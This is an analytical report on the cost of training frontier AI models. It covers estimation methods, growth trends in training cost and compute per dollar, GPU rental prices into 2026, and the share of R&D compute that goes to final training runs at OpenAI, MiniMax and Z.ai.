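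| Cloud-rental cost | $78 million | $191 million |

Gemini Ultra cost more than twice as much as GPT-4 at rental prices, but a quarter less by amortised cost. Both comparisons could be right, because Google gets its chips for less than its customers pay to use them, but the size of that advantage is a guess. Using the low estimate of the TPU's cost would cut Gemini Ultra's amortised cost to around $15 million, and using the high estimate would raise it to $60 million or more, well above GPT-4's. The study gives the cost of acquiring Nvidia hardware to within a factor of two either way, but the true figure for TPUs could be anywhere from a fifth of the estimate to four times as much.

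### Comparisons with reported bills

Cottier and colleagues found only two models for which developers had reported both the computing they used and what it cost. One was BLOOM, a language model that an international research collaboration released in 2022. Its developers reported 1.16 million A100-hours for the final run. They had a grant of €3 million for the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, so its share of the grant was about $1.2 million. The paper gives an amortised estimate of $0.8 million in one place and $0.9 million in another, and a cloud-rental estimate of $2 million.

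The other model was Meta's OPT-175B. Meta's engineers kept a public logbook, which records 793.5 hours of training at about $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The cloud-rental estimate was 25% too low and the amortised estimate 65% too low.

The amortised method came closer to the reported cost for BLOOM, and the cloud-rental method came closer for OPT-175B. This is not very surprising, because Meta's figure for OPT-175B is an hourly charge multiplied by hours, which is how the cloud-rental method works, while BLOOM's is a share of a research grant.

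Both developers published their chip-hours, so these two cases test only the price estimates. The hardest part is estimating chip-hours, which are uncertain by about a factor of three for most frontier models. The study's overall range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate puts GPT-4's training cost between $12 million and $160 million. The method can't determine what OpenAI actually paid Microsoft, which depends on a private contract.

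### How fast costs grew

Estimates of growth rates are much more reliable. Cottier and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date for each of several measures of cost.

| Measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | 41 | 2.4 times | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 22 | 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.7 |
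| Cloud rental | 36 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Hardware acquisition | 40 | 2.5 times | 2.1 to 3.0 |

Cloud-rental costs are about twice as high as amortised costs on average, yet they grow at nearly the same rate, because an error of the same proportion in every estimate doesn't change the growth rate. Even an error that changes over time has a limited effect. If the estimates were accurate in 2016 but had fallen to half the true cost by 2023, true costs would have grown about 2.65 times a year rather than the study's 2.4.

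The growth rate also barely changed when Cottier and colleagues varied their assumptions. Assuming depreciation of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowered the cost estimates by 15% on average, and assuming 0.18 raised them by 10%, but neither changed the growth rate significantly. Faster depreciation makes a chip worth less at the start of a training run, but the run then uses up a larger share of the chip's remaining value, so the two effects partly cancel. Growth rates were also similar when they counted the top 3, 5 or 20 models of each period instead of the top 10.

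Leaving out the TPU models made a bigger difference, and the faster growth may be nearer the truth. The study's cost estimates for Google's chips stay at about $5,000 through four generations, while the prices it records for Nvidia's leading chips rose from $5,699 in 2016 to $15,000 in 2020. Rising chip prices therefore increase the estimated cost of models trained on Nvidia's chips but not on Google's. If TPUs also became more expensive to design and build, the growth estimate of 2.4 is too low. But part of the rise in Nvidia's prices was probably profit, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips. Removing the TPU models also removes almost half of the sample.

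Because growth compounds, the two ends of the interval, 2.0 and 2.9 times a year, lead to very different costs. Over seven years, costs rise 128-fold at the lower rate and more than 1,700-fold at the higher one. Individual models also lie far from the trend line, since release date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of amortised cost.

Other estimates from the same organisation are a little higher. In January 2023, Epoch AI found that training costs grew by about half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times, a year for systems published between 2009 and 2022. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports a rate equivalent to 2.8 times a year. The 2025 revision of the main study changed little. The original summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), covered 45 models and gave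 annual growth of 2.6 times for cloud-rental cost, with the same central figure of 2.4 for amortised cost. These results all draw on much the same data and methods, so their agreement is weaker support than independent studies would give.

Choosing famous models by hand gives a very different growth rate. Stanford HAI's cloud-rental estimates run from $930 for the original Transformer in 2017 to $191 million for Gemini Ultra, which would mean costs grew more than sixfold a year. But the Transformer, which introduced the design behind today's language models, was a small run even for 2017. The same list includes Meta's Llama 2 70B, which cost $3.9 million in 2023, less than the $4.3 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 three years earlier. Measuring growth at the frontier requires a consistent rule, such as taking the ten largest models at each date.

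### Estimates since 2023

Epoch AI has continued to add cost estimates to its model database, using the amortised method and 2023 dollars. Only 225 of the 3,731 models have a cost estimate, whereas 1,429 have a FLOP count. Many developers reveal enough about parameters and training data for a FLOP estimate but say nothing about hardware. The database lists the number of chips for 23% of the models and the training time for 15%.

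The largest run with a detailed public estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million chip-hours on H100s, which would cost about $490 million at rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. A second calculation, from hardware depreciation and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, also gives $490 million. Both calculations use the same chip-hour estimate, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right. It is based on vague public statements by xAI and assumptions about how much larger the run was than the one for Grok 3.

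There is some reason to doubt those inputs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that much arithmetic in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, above the usual 30–50%. Training partly with 8-bit numbers could explain this. Otherwise, either the FLOP count is too high or the run took more chip-hours, and cost more, than estimated.

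Epoch AI has estimated the cloud cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. There seem to be no comparable public estimates for the leading 2025 models from Anthropic and Google, or for the 2026 flagships of any of the large American developers. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known more than a year after the model's release.

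Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run to date in the database, which rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. The chart gives only a lower bound on the cost of the frontier in 2026, because the newest models have no estimates and the record can rise only when somebody estimates the cost of a more expensive run. Tenfold growth over more than three years is only about twofold a year, but this apparent slowdown may reflect the missing estimates.

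Comparing GPT-4 with Grok 4 avoids the missing year, but leaves only two models. The cost rose about twelvefold in 28 months if GPT-4 cost $40 million, and about sixfold if it cost $78 million. This is growth of 2.9 or 2.2 times a year, on either side of the earlier trend. The rates differ because the amortised and cloud-rental estimates are a factor of two apart for GPT-4 but agree for Grok 4. Training compute rose about 25-fold over the same period, so a dollar bought about two to four times as much compute for Grok 4 as for GPT-4.

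## How much computation a dollar buys, and how that changes

If the estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are right, the amount of arithmetic that a dollar buys grew 1.4 to 1.8 times a year between the two models. Two models are thin evidence, but chip prices offer a check. Hardware analysts compare chips by price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys:

price-performance = peak FLOP/s / price

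How much computation a dollar buys depends on how you measure a chip's speed and price. A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, and its price can mean the launch price, a rental rate, a share of a complete server's price, or what the chip cost its designer to make.

### The main series

Cottier and colleagues took their depreciation rate from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which has price data for 33 chips used in machine learning. The study measures speed at 32-bit precision. It adjusts each chip's launch price for inflation and spreads it over two years of use. For chips without a known launch price, such as TPUs, it uses Google Cloud's rental price in July 2023 after removing an assumed 40% profit margin. Price-performance measured this way grew by a factor of 1.38 a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude.

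How much computation a dollar buys depends heavily on the number format. At 32 bits, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, performed the most operations per dollar of any chip in the study. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 performed about ten times as many operations per dollar. Neither card is well suited to a large training cluster, which needs fast links between chips.

The newest series, also from Epoch AI, covers 24 chips sold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format, so that one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit operations. It then adds up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid for them. This measure of performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year.

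A third rate can be calculated from Epoch AI's finding that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while their hardware cost doubled. This implies that performance per dollar grew 25% a year.

| Series | Measure of performance | Measure of price | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 machine-learning chips, to 2023 | Peak 32-bit speed | Launch or adjusted rental price | 1.38 times (90% range 1.26 to 1.51) |
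| General graphics chips, 2006–2021 | Peak 32-bit speed | Launch price | 1.32 times |
| Leading AI supercomputers, to 2025 | Speed of the whole cluster | Hardware cost | 1.25 times |
| 24 chips, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | Peak speed × bits | Purchase price | 1.49 times (90% range 1.36 to 1.66) |

The 49% is an average of two different periods. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which accounted for nearly 80% of spending by the end of 2025. Individual chips hardly became better value. The H100's performance per dollar rose by about 25% in almost three years, partly because of the inflation adjustment. So nearly all of the progress comes when buyers switch generations, and a 12-quarter trend that contains one big switch is weak evidence about the next 12 quarters.

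A longer comparison supports the rate, however. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but performs about 200 times as much computation. It therefore provides 37 times as much computation per dollar, which is also growth of about 1.49 times a year if the chips are nine years apart.

Servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of the rest depends on how much power the chips use, and the 2023 study found that operations per watt grew by a factor of about 1.26 a year. If computation per dollar grows at the 1.49 rate for servers and the 1.26 rate for everything else, a dollar spent on the whole data centre buys about 1.39 times as much computation as the year before.

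### Why the growth rates do not multiply out

Training costs grew 2.4 times a year and price-performance grew 1.38 times, so training compute should have grown about 3.3 times a year. Yet Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and its 2024 estimate was 4 to 5 times. At the 2024 rate, FLOP per dollar must have grown 1.7 to 2.1 times a year. Over the seven years from 2016 to 2023, the gap between growth of 3.3 times a year and growth of 4 to 5 times a year compounds to a factor of between 4 and 18.

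Most of the gap probably comes from developers moving their training to 16-bit number formats during this period, since the 1.38 rate is based on 32-bit speeds. On average, a chip with special circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic runs about 8 times as fast in that format as at 32 bits, and the H100 runs about 15 times as fast. An eightfold gain over seven years works out to 1.35 times a year, which brings the predicted growth in compute to 4.5 times a year. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their rate leaves out these gains.

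Each switch to a format with fewer bits gives a one-time gain in speed. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speeds have grown by 36% a year and that 32-bit speeds have followed a similar trend. Switching formats therefore gave developers faster computation but left its growth rate about the same. They can still move from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, but the H100 is only twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and there are few bits left to remove after that.

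Rising utilisation could also have contributed. The 2023 hardware study cites a range of 20% to 70% for machine-learning training. If typical utilisation had doubled from 20% to 40% over the seven years, FLOP per dollar would have grown by an additional factor of 1.1 a year. No good data series shows whether this happened, and utilisation can't exceed 100%, so it can't sustain growth for long.

The samples also differ. The cost trend starts in 2016 and includes systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while the fivefold figure covers only language models since 2020. Leaving out the models trained on TPUs raises cost growth to 3.0 times a year, and 3.0 × 1.38 is 4.1. Including the format gains raises that to 5.6, which is more than the higher estimate of compute growth. These factors could more than account for the gap, but the published data aren't enough to determine how much each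 contributes.

Converting a FLOP trend into dollars with the 32-bit rate overstates how fast costs rise. If compute grows fivefold a year for five years, dividing that growth by 1.38 each year gives a cost increase of about 620-fold, while dividing by 2.1 gives about 77-fold.

### Rental prices since 2024

The purchase-price series ends in 2025, so rental markets are the best evidence about 2026. Rents fell until late 2025. Crosley (2025) reports in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* that an index of H100 rents from the data company Silicon Data fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, and that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, cut its H100 prices by about 44% that same month.

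The price of a one-year H100 contract then rose 38% in five months, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These figures come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which tracks contracts by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers. For a developer renting the same chips, the increase cancels a year of progress at the 1.38 rate. The hypothetical 10^26 FLOP run would have cost $136 million at the October price and $189 million at the March price.

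SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from a busy market. But other sources agree on the direction of prices. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, a Taiwanese news report from August 2026, gives newer Silicon Data figures. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* covers the cloud company Nebius, and IntuitionLabs compares price lists from AWS and others.

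| H100 price per hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) | −23% |
| One-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Silicon Data | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Nearly $3 (August 2026) | About +50% |
| AWS, prepaid blocks | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% |
| Nebius, list price | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |

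Moving to newer chips would have offset only part of the increase. Silicon Data's price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from a little under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. The B200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.3 times the H100's, so in August it cost about $2.50 for each H100's worth of speed. That was cheaper than an H100 in August but more expensive than an H100 in January. A developer who used whichever chip was cheaper per operation in each month still paid about a quarter more per operation in August than in January.

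The exact size of the increase is uncertain. In October 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published rental data from a company called Ornn, and two news reports on the data disagree. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report, gives 54%. The Russian report presents increases of 9% to 143% as changes since January, but the Asianet article describes the same range as the distance above a depreciation line. The Russian report also has H100 rents falling to about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis found contract prices climbing. Short-term rents and contract prices may have moved in different directions for a few months.

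Broad averages can also mislead because the mix of chips changes. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median advertised price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. That group runs from the RTX 5090, a gaming card, to the B300, one of Nvidia's most expensive chips. If sellers list more B300s, the median can rise even when no individual price does.

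Chip production was growing during the shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Rents still rose, so demand must have been growing faster than supply. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the demand to coding agents and to image and video generation.

### Memory costs and sellers' margins

Memory was another cause of higher prices. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that memory made up 63% of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024. Processors accounted for 13–14%. Digital Today reports a range of 54% to 73% for memory's share when uncertainty about every component is included. According to Epoch AI,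 total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

A rising share doesn't prove that memory prices rose, because newer chips also carry more memory. But SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for two types of ordinary memory were heading for four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left fewer chips to rent.

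Rising component prices also inflate spending figures. According to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026), about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned $190 billion of capital spending for its 2026 financial year is due to higher prices. Anyone using that budget to measure effort would mistake the $25 billion for extra computing capacity.

A memory shortage raises the price of a chip by a smaller percentage when the seller's margin is larger. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture, while Epoch AI uses a 2023 sale price of $30,000. If memory is half of the manufacturing cost and its price doubles, the chip costs about $2,700 more to make. Nvidia's price would rise by 9% if it passed on the full increase. Google and Amazon get their own chips for little more than they cost to make, so the same doubling could raise their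 cost per chip by nearly half.

Profit margins also affect comparisons between chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but the TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. A company that replaces Nvidia's chips with its own can therefore get more FLOP per dollar with no improvement in the technology. A cut in Nvidia's prices would also raise FLOP per dollar without any technical improvement.

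### Contracts and countries

Developers of frontier models rarely pay the current market rate. According to SemiAnalysis, AI laboratories dominate the market for rental contracts of four or five years, so a laboratory that signed in 2024 may still be paying 2024 prices. These contracts can cover tens of thousands of chips. Some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the rate they agreed two or three years earlier, while others have offered AWS $14 an hour for short-term use of a B200.

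So two developers can pay very different amounts for the same run in the same month. The developer with the old contract pays less, but by using the chips it gives up nearly as much as the other developer pays, because it could sublet them at the higher price. SemiAnalysis has heard of renters doing this.

Advertised prices vary even more. In July 2026, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces and as much as $12.29 from the largest cloud companies. These prices come with different levels of support and reliability, but an estimate that uses "the cloud price" of an H100 could still be several times too high or too low.

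Prices also differ between countries. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs* reports that in 2024, small Chinese cloud companies rented out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, compared with about $10 in the United States. The difference seems to have narrowed by October 2026. SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* describes a Beijing buyer offering 88,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 server. At the 2025 average of 7.2 yuan to the dollar, that is about $2.12 per chip-hour, compared with $2.74 in the index of completed rentals from the same month. The $2.12 figure is based on one buyer's offer, and exchange rates have changed since 2025.

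A chip that is cheaper to rent can still be a more expensive source of computation. The H20, which Nvidia slowed to comply with American export rules, rents in China for about half as much as an H100. At purchase prices, a dollar spent on H20s buys only a third as much peak performance as a dollar spent on H100s. A Chinese developer limited to H20s would therefore need a much larger budget than an American one to reach the same FLOP.

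### Why a FLOP is not a constant unit

Counting FLOP avoids these price problems, but the amount of useful work in a FLOP also changes. If a developer switches a training run on H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and keeps the same chips busy for the same time, the FLOP count can double at no extra cost. Epoch AI's database of models would then record twice as much compute, but its newest price-performance series gives the two formats equal weight, so dividing growth in compute by growth in price-performance mixes two units.

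Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, but nobody knows by how much. It is lower because the model has to generate text, which requires a chip to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, and the chip's arithmetic circuits often sit idle while they wait. Denain and Wu give 15–35% for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, an operation in reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as one in pre-training under the main-text range and 7 times as much under the appendix range. A developer that divides its training budget equally between the two stages would then perform only 30% or 12% of its FLOP in reinforcement learning.

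Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic, so faster chips do not solve this. The 2023 hardware study found that peak speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, doubled about every four years. Over eight years, speed would grow roughly elevenfold and bandwidth only fourfold. This gap also helps explain why chip designers spend so much on memory, which does not raise a chip's peak FLOP/s but lets the chip get closer to that peak in practice.

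The useful work per operation can also rise. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Agentic inference means running AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. At each step, the system uses a long text that has barely changed since the previous step. Good software stores earlier results instead of recalculating them, so performance depends heavily on memory, networks and how the software divides the work, as SemiAnalysis explains. By Epoch AI's figures, each unit of computing capacity could do nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

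Chip makers advertise much larger gains. NVIDIA cites a benchmark in which a GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. NVIDIA, which sells these chips, chose the comparison, and it measures work per unit of power rather than per dollar. Still, the GB300's peak performance per dollar is only 2.3 times the H100's, so the peak figures probably understate the progress in running agents.

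These results are for using models, not training them. But reinforcement learning increasingly has models practise long tasks of the same kind, so more efficient inference should make that part of training cheaper too. It could reduce the dollar cost, the FLOP count or both, depending on whether the software avoids calculations or reduces the idle time between them.

### Inflation and a law with two thresholds

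The adjustment for general inflation that economists often use to compare spending across years is far too small for AI computing. In Epoch AI's newest series, price-performance grew 45% a year in ordinary dollars and 49% after adjustment with the consumer price index, which tracks the prices households pay. Chips bought in 2025 provided about 2.35 times as much performance per dollar as chips bought in 2023, while the dollar lost only about 6% of its value as measured by the consumer price index.

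Adjusting for general inflation can also miss a rise in the price of computing. When H100 contract prices rose by 38% in five months, consumer prices rose by perhaps 1 or 2%. After adjustment for inflation, an AI laboratory's fixed budget would have seemed to buy almost as much computing as before, when it actually bought over a quarter less. For another of its hardware series, Epoch AI uses a producer price index for the data industry. This index is more relevant to computing, but it still doesn't measure the price per operation.

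California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers of models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The hypothetical run, at $160 million and a little over 10^26 FLOP, would have been covered. If a dollar bought 1.38 times as many operations each year, a run of the same size would cost less than $100 million after about a year and a half, and the bill would not cover it.

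The 1.38 rate is already adjusted for inflation, so the run would remain covered for a year and a half if the $100 million line rose with consumer prices. With a fixed line and 3% inflation, it would remain covered for about 19 months.

Actual prices have been less regular. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s at 35% utilisation costs less than $100 million when each GPU rents for under about $1.25 an hour. One-year contract prices fell fairly close to that in October 2025 and then rose. A developer could also bring the cost below $100 million through engineering alone. At $2 an hour, using 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, and raising utilisation to 50% would cut the cost of the run to about $56 million without changing its FLOP count.

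A threshold based only on FLOP has the opposite problem, because it would still cover the 10^26 run however cheap that run became. After five years at the 1.38 rate, the run would cost about $32 million, and the law would reach many smaller companies that legislators may never have meant to regulate. If the law required both conditions, the dollar threshold would eventually determine which models it covered. After the same five years, $100 million would buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could exceed the FLOP threshold threefold before the law applied.

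## The final training run as a share of research spending

Most published training costs cover the training of one model, as does the $100 million threshold in SB 1047. The best-known figure is the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for its V3 model in December 2024. Evidence from three other developers suggests that final training runs account for only about 10% to 23% of spending on R&D compute, so figures like DeepSeek's probably leave out most of that spending.

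### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage of training. The chips were H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower links between chips.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
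| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek counted the chip-hours but assumed a cloud-rental price for them, so the total may differ from what the company paid. Its cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 57 days to supply those hours. Buying the cluster would have cost about $80 million at the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier for the hypothetical run.

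The chip-hours are plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to average about 35% of their 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary level of utilisation. DeepSeek made it easier to reach by doing much of the arithmetic in 8 bits.

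DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The company did a good deal of this work, including testing two central parts of V3's design in an earlier model, V2, and running experiments on 8-bit training and on how to divide work within the network. It also trained V3 partly on material from its R1 series of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The 5,000 chip-hours of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are very unlikely to include the computing time used to develop those models.

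In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators took $5.6 million to be the cost of R1 or even of everything DeepSeek had done. They compared it with the billions American companies were spending, and technology shares fell sharply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

The comparison was mismatched because OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, about $5 billion or 900 times DeepSeek's figure, paid for a whole year of research, while DeepSeek's figure covered only V3's final training run. A better comparison is with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that DeepSeek considers similar to V3 in performance. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, its final run would have cost $16 million to $80 million, or 3 to 14 times as much as V3's.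 V3 also came out seven months later, when developers knew more about training efficiently.

### Estimates for three companies

To find the share of R&D compute that goes to final runs, researchers need a company's total bill and the cost of the runs behind its released models. Companies rarely disclose either.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024. The reports put that spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which means that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024 and charged half of it to that year. This brings the total to $5 billion, nearly all of it rent paid to cloud companies.

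Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It based most of these estimates on training FLOP, including those for GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo. For GPT-4.5 it had better evidence about the hardware, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million. This is roughly four-fifths of the total for all the final runs, so the estimate of their share of OpenAI's research spending depends mainly on GPT-4.5.

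The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed their spending on R&D compute in their listing documents. Denain and Wu used the latest four quarters of data available for each company. They assumed that developers spend the money some months before a model comes out, so they matched each period with the models released in the four quarters beginning one quarter later. When a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

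They converted each model's FLOP into dollars with the identity described earlier. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price, and for FLOP where the developer had disclosed too little. The table gives their results, with the dollar cost of the final runs calculated from the shares.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
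| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs | About $480 million | About $32 million | About $27 million |
| Final runs as a share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| R&D compute per dollar of final runs | $10.40 | $4.40 | $8.10 |

Company accounts often use the word "training" for experiments and other work outside the final runs. MiniMax records the costs of training, fine-tuning and experimentation together as research and development, and records the cost of running models for customers separately. Its cloud bill "relating to training" was 461% of its revenue in 2024, but final runs probably accounted for only a small part of that. If OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million, most of its $3 billion for training compute must have gone to other work. Epoch AI cites a press report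 that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. The report does not separate final runs from experiments, so dividing the $4.1 billion by the number of models Anthropic released would greatly overstate the cost of a final run.

### How far off the shares could be

The estimate of OpenAI's share could be too high or too low. If the company amortises research compute over four years, its R&D compute cost $7 billion and the share falls to about 7%. If the reported $1 billion was the whole year's research compute, the share rises to 12%.

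The share of OpenAI's R&D compute that went to final runs depends heavily on the cost of GPT-4.5. Treating Epoch AI's three ranges as independent gives an 80% interval of about $200 million to $750 million for that run. Cottier and colleagues report that in April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. It isn't clear which costs he was including. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, final runs made up about 6% of the total, and if it cost $1 billion, they made up 22%.

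For the Chinese companies, the uncertainty about price and utilisation alone is large. Even if Denain and Wu knew every model's FLOP exactly, their ranges for these two inputs would give 80% intervals of roughly 13% to 39% for MiniMax and 7% to 21% for Z.ai. In each simulation, they draw one price and one utilisation for all the models because market conditions affect every model at once, so an error in the assumed price would not average out across a company's models.

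MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu's central estimate for its final run is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, but revenue is weak evidence of a training run's size. They put Hailuo 02 at about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, although $18 million is more than half of the $32 million in the table. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, MiniMax's share would be nearly half.

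Z.ai's $216 million total covers only fees paid to outside computing suppliers and leaves out the hardware the company owns and leases. Including the cost of that hardware would lower the final run's share. If that cost equaled a fifth of the disclosed fees, for example, the share would be about 10%.

The exact percentages and the ranking of the three companies are unreliable. The finding that final runs take less than half of research spending is much more reliable, because only several large errors in the same direction would overturn it. Three companies are still a small sample, and Google, Meta and xAI may divide their computing differently.

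The estimates may also be out of date, because all three research programmes have grown. Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026) reports that MiniMax's R&D expenses rose 139% to $297 million in the first half of 2026. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that Z.ai's rose 45% in 2025, partly because it paid more for outside computing. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a further 34% rise to 2.13 billion yuan, or nearly $300 million at the 2025 exchange rate. These sums include staff pay, so they can't replace the R&D compute figures in the table.

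OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That sum covers serving customers as well as research. Nobody seems to have published newer estimates of the share of research spending that goes to final training runs at any of the three companies.

### Why the new ratios exceed the old ones

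Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. The three companies' shares imply a multiple of about 4 to 10. MiniMax has the lowest multiple, which is slightly above the top of the earlier range.

The earlier range came from a few models and a good deal of judgement. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, for a multiplier of 1.14 before counting failures or other experiments. BLOOM's final run used 37% of its project's energy, for a multiplier of 2.7. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. One published estimate for Meta's AI systems had one unit of experimentation for every two of training, but "training" included some retraining and tuning. The top of the range, 4, allows for several large experiments before the final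 run and isn't taken from any particular project.

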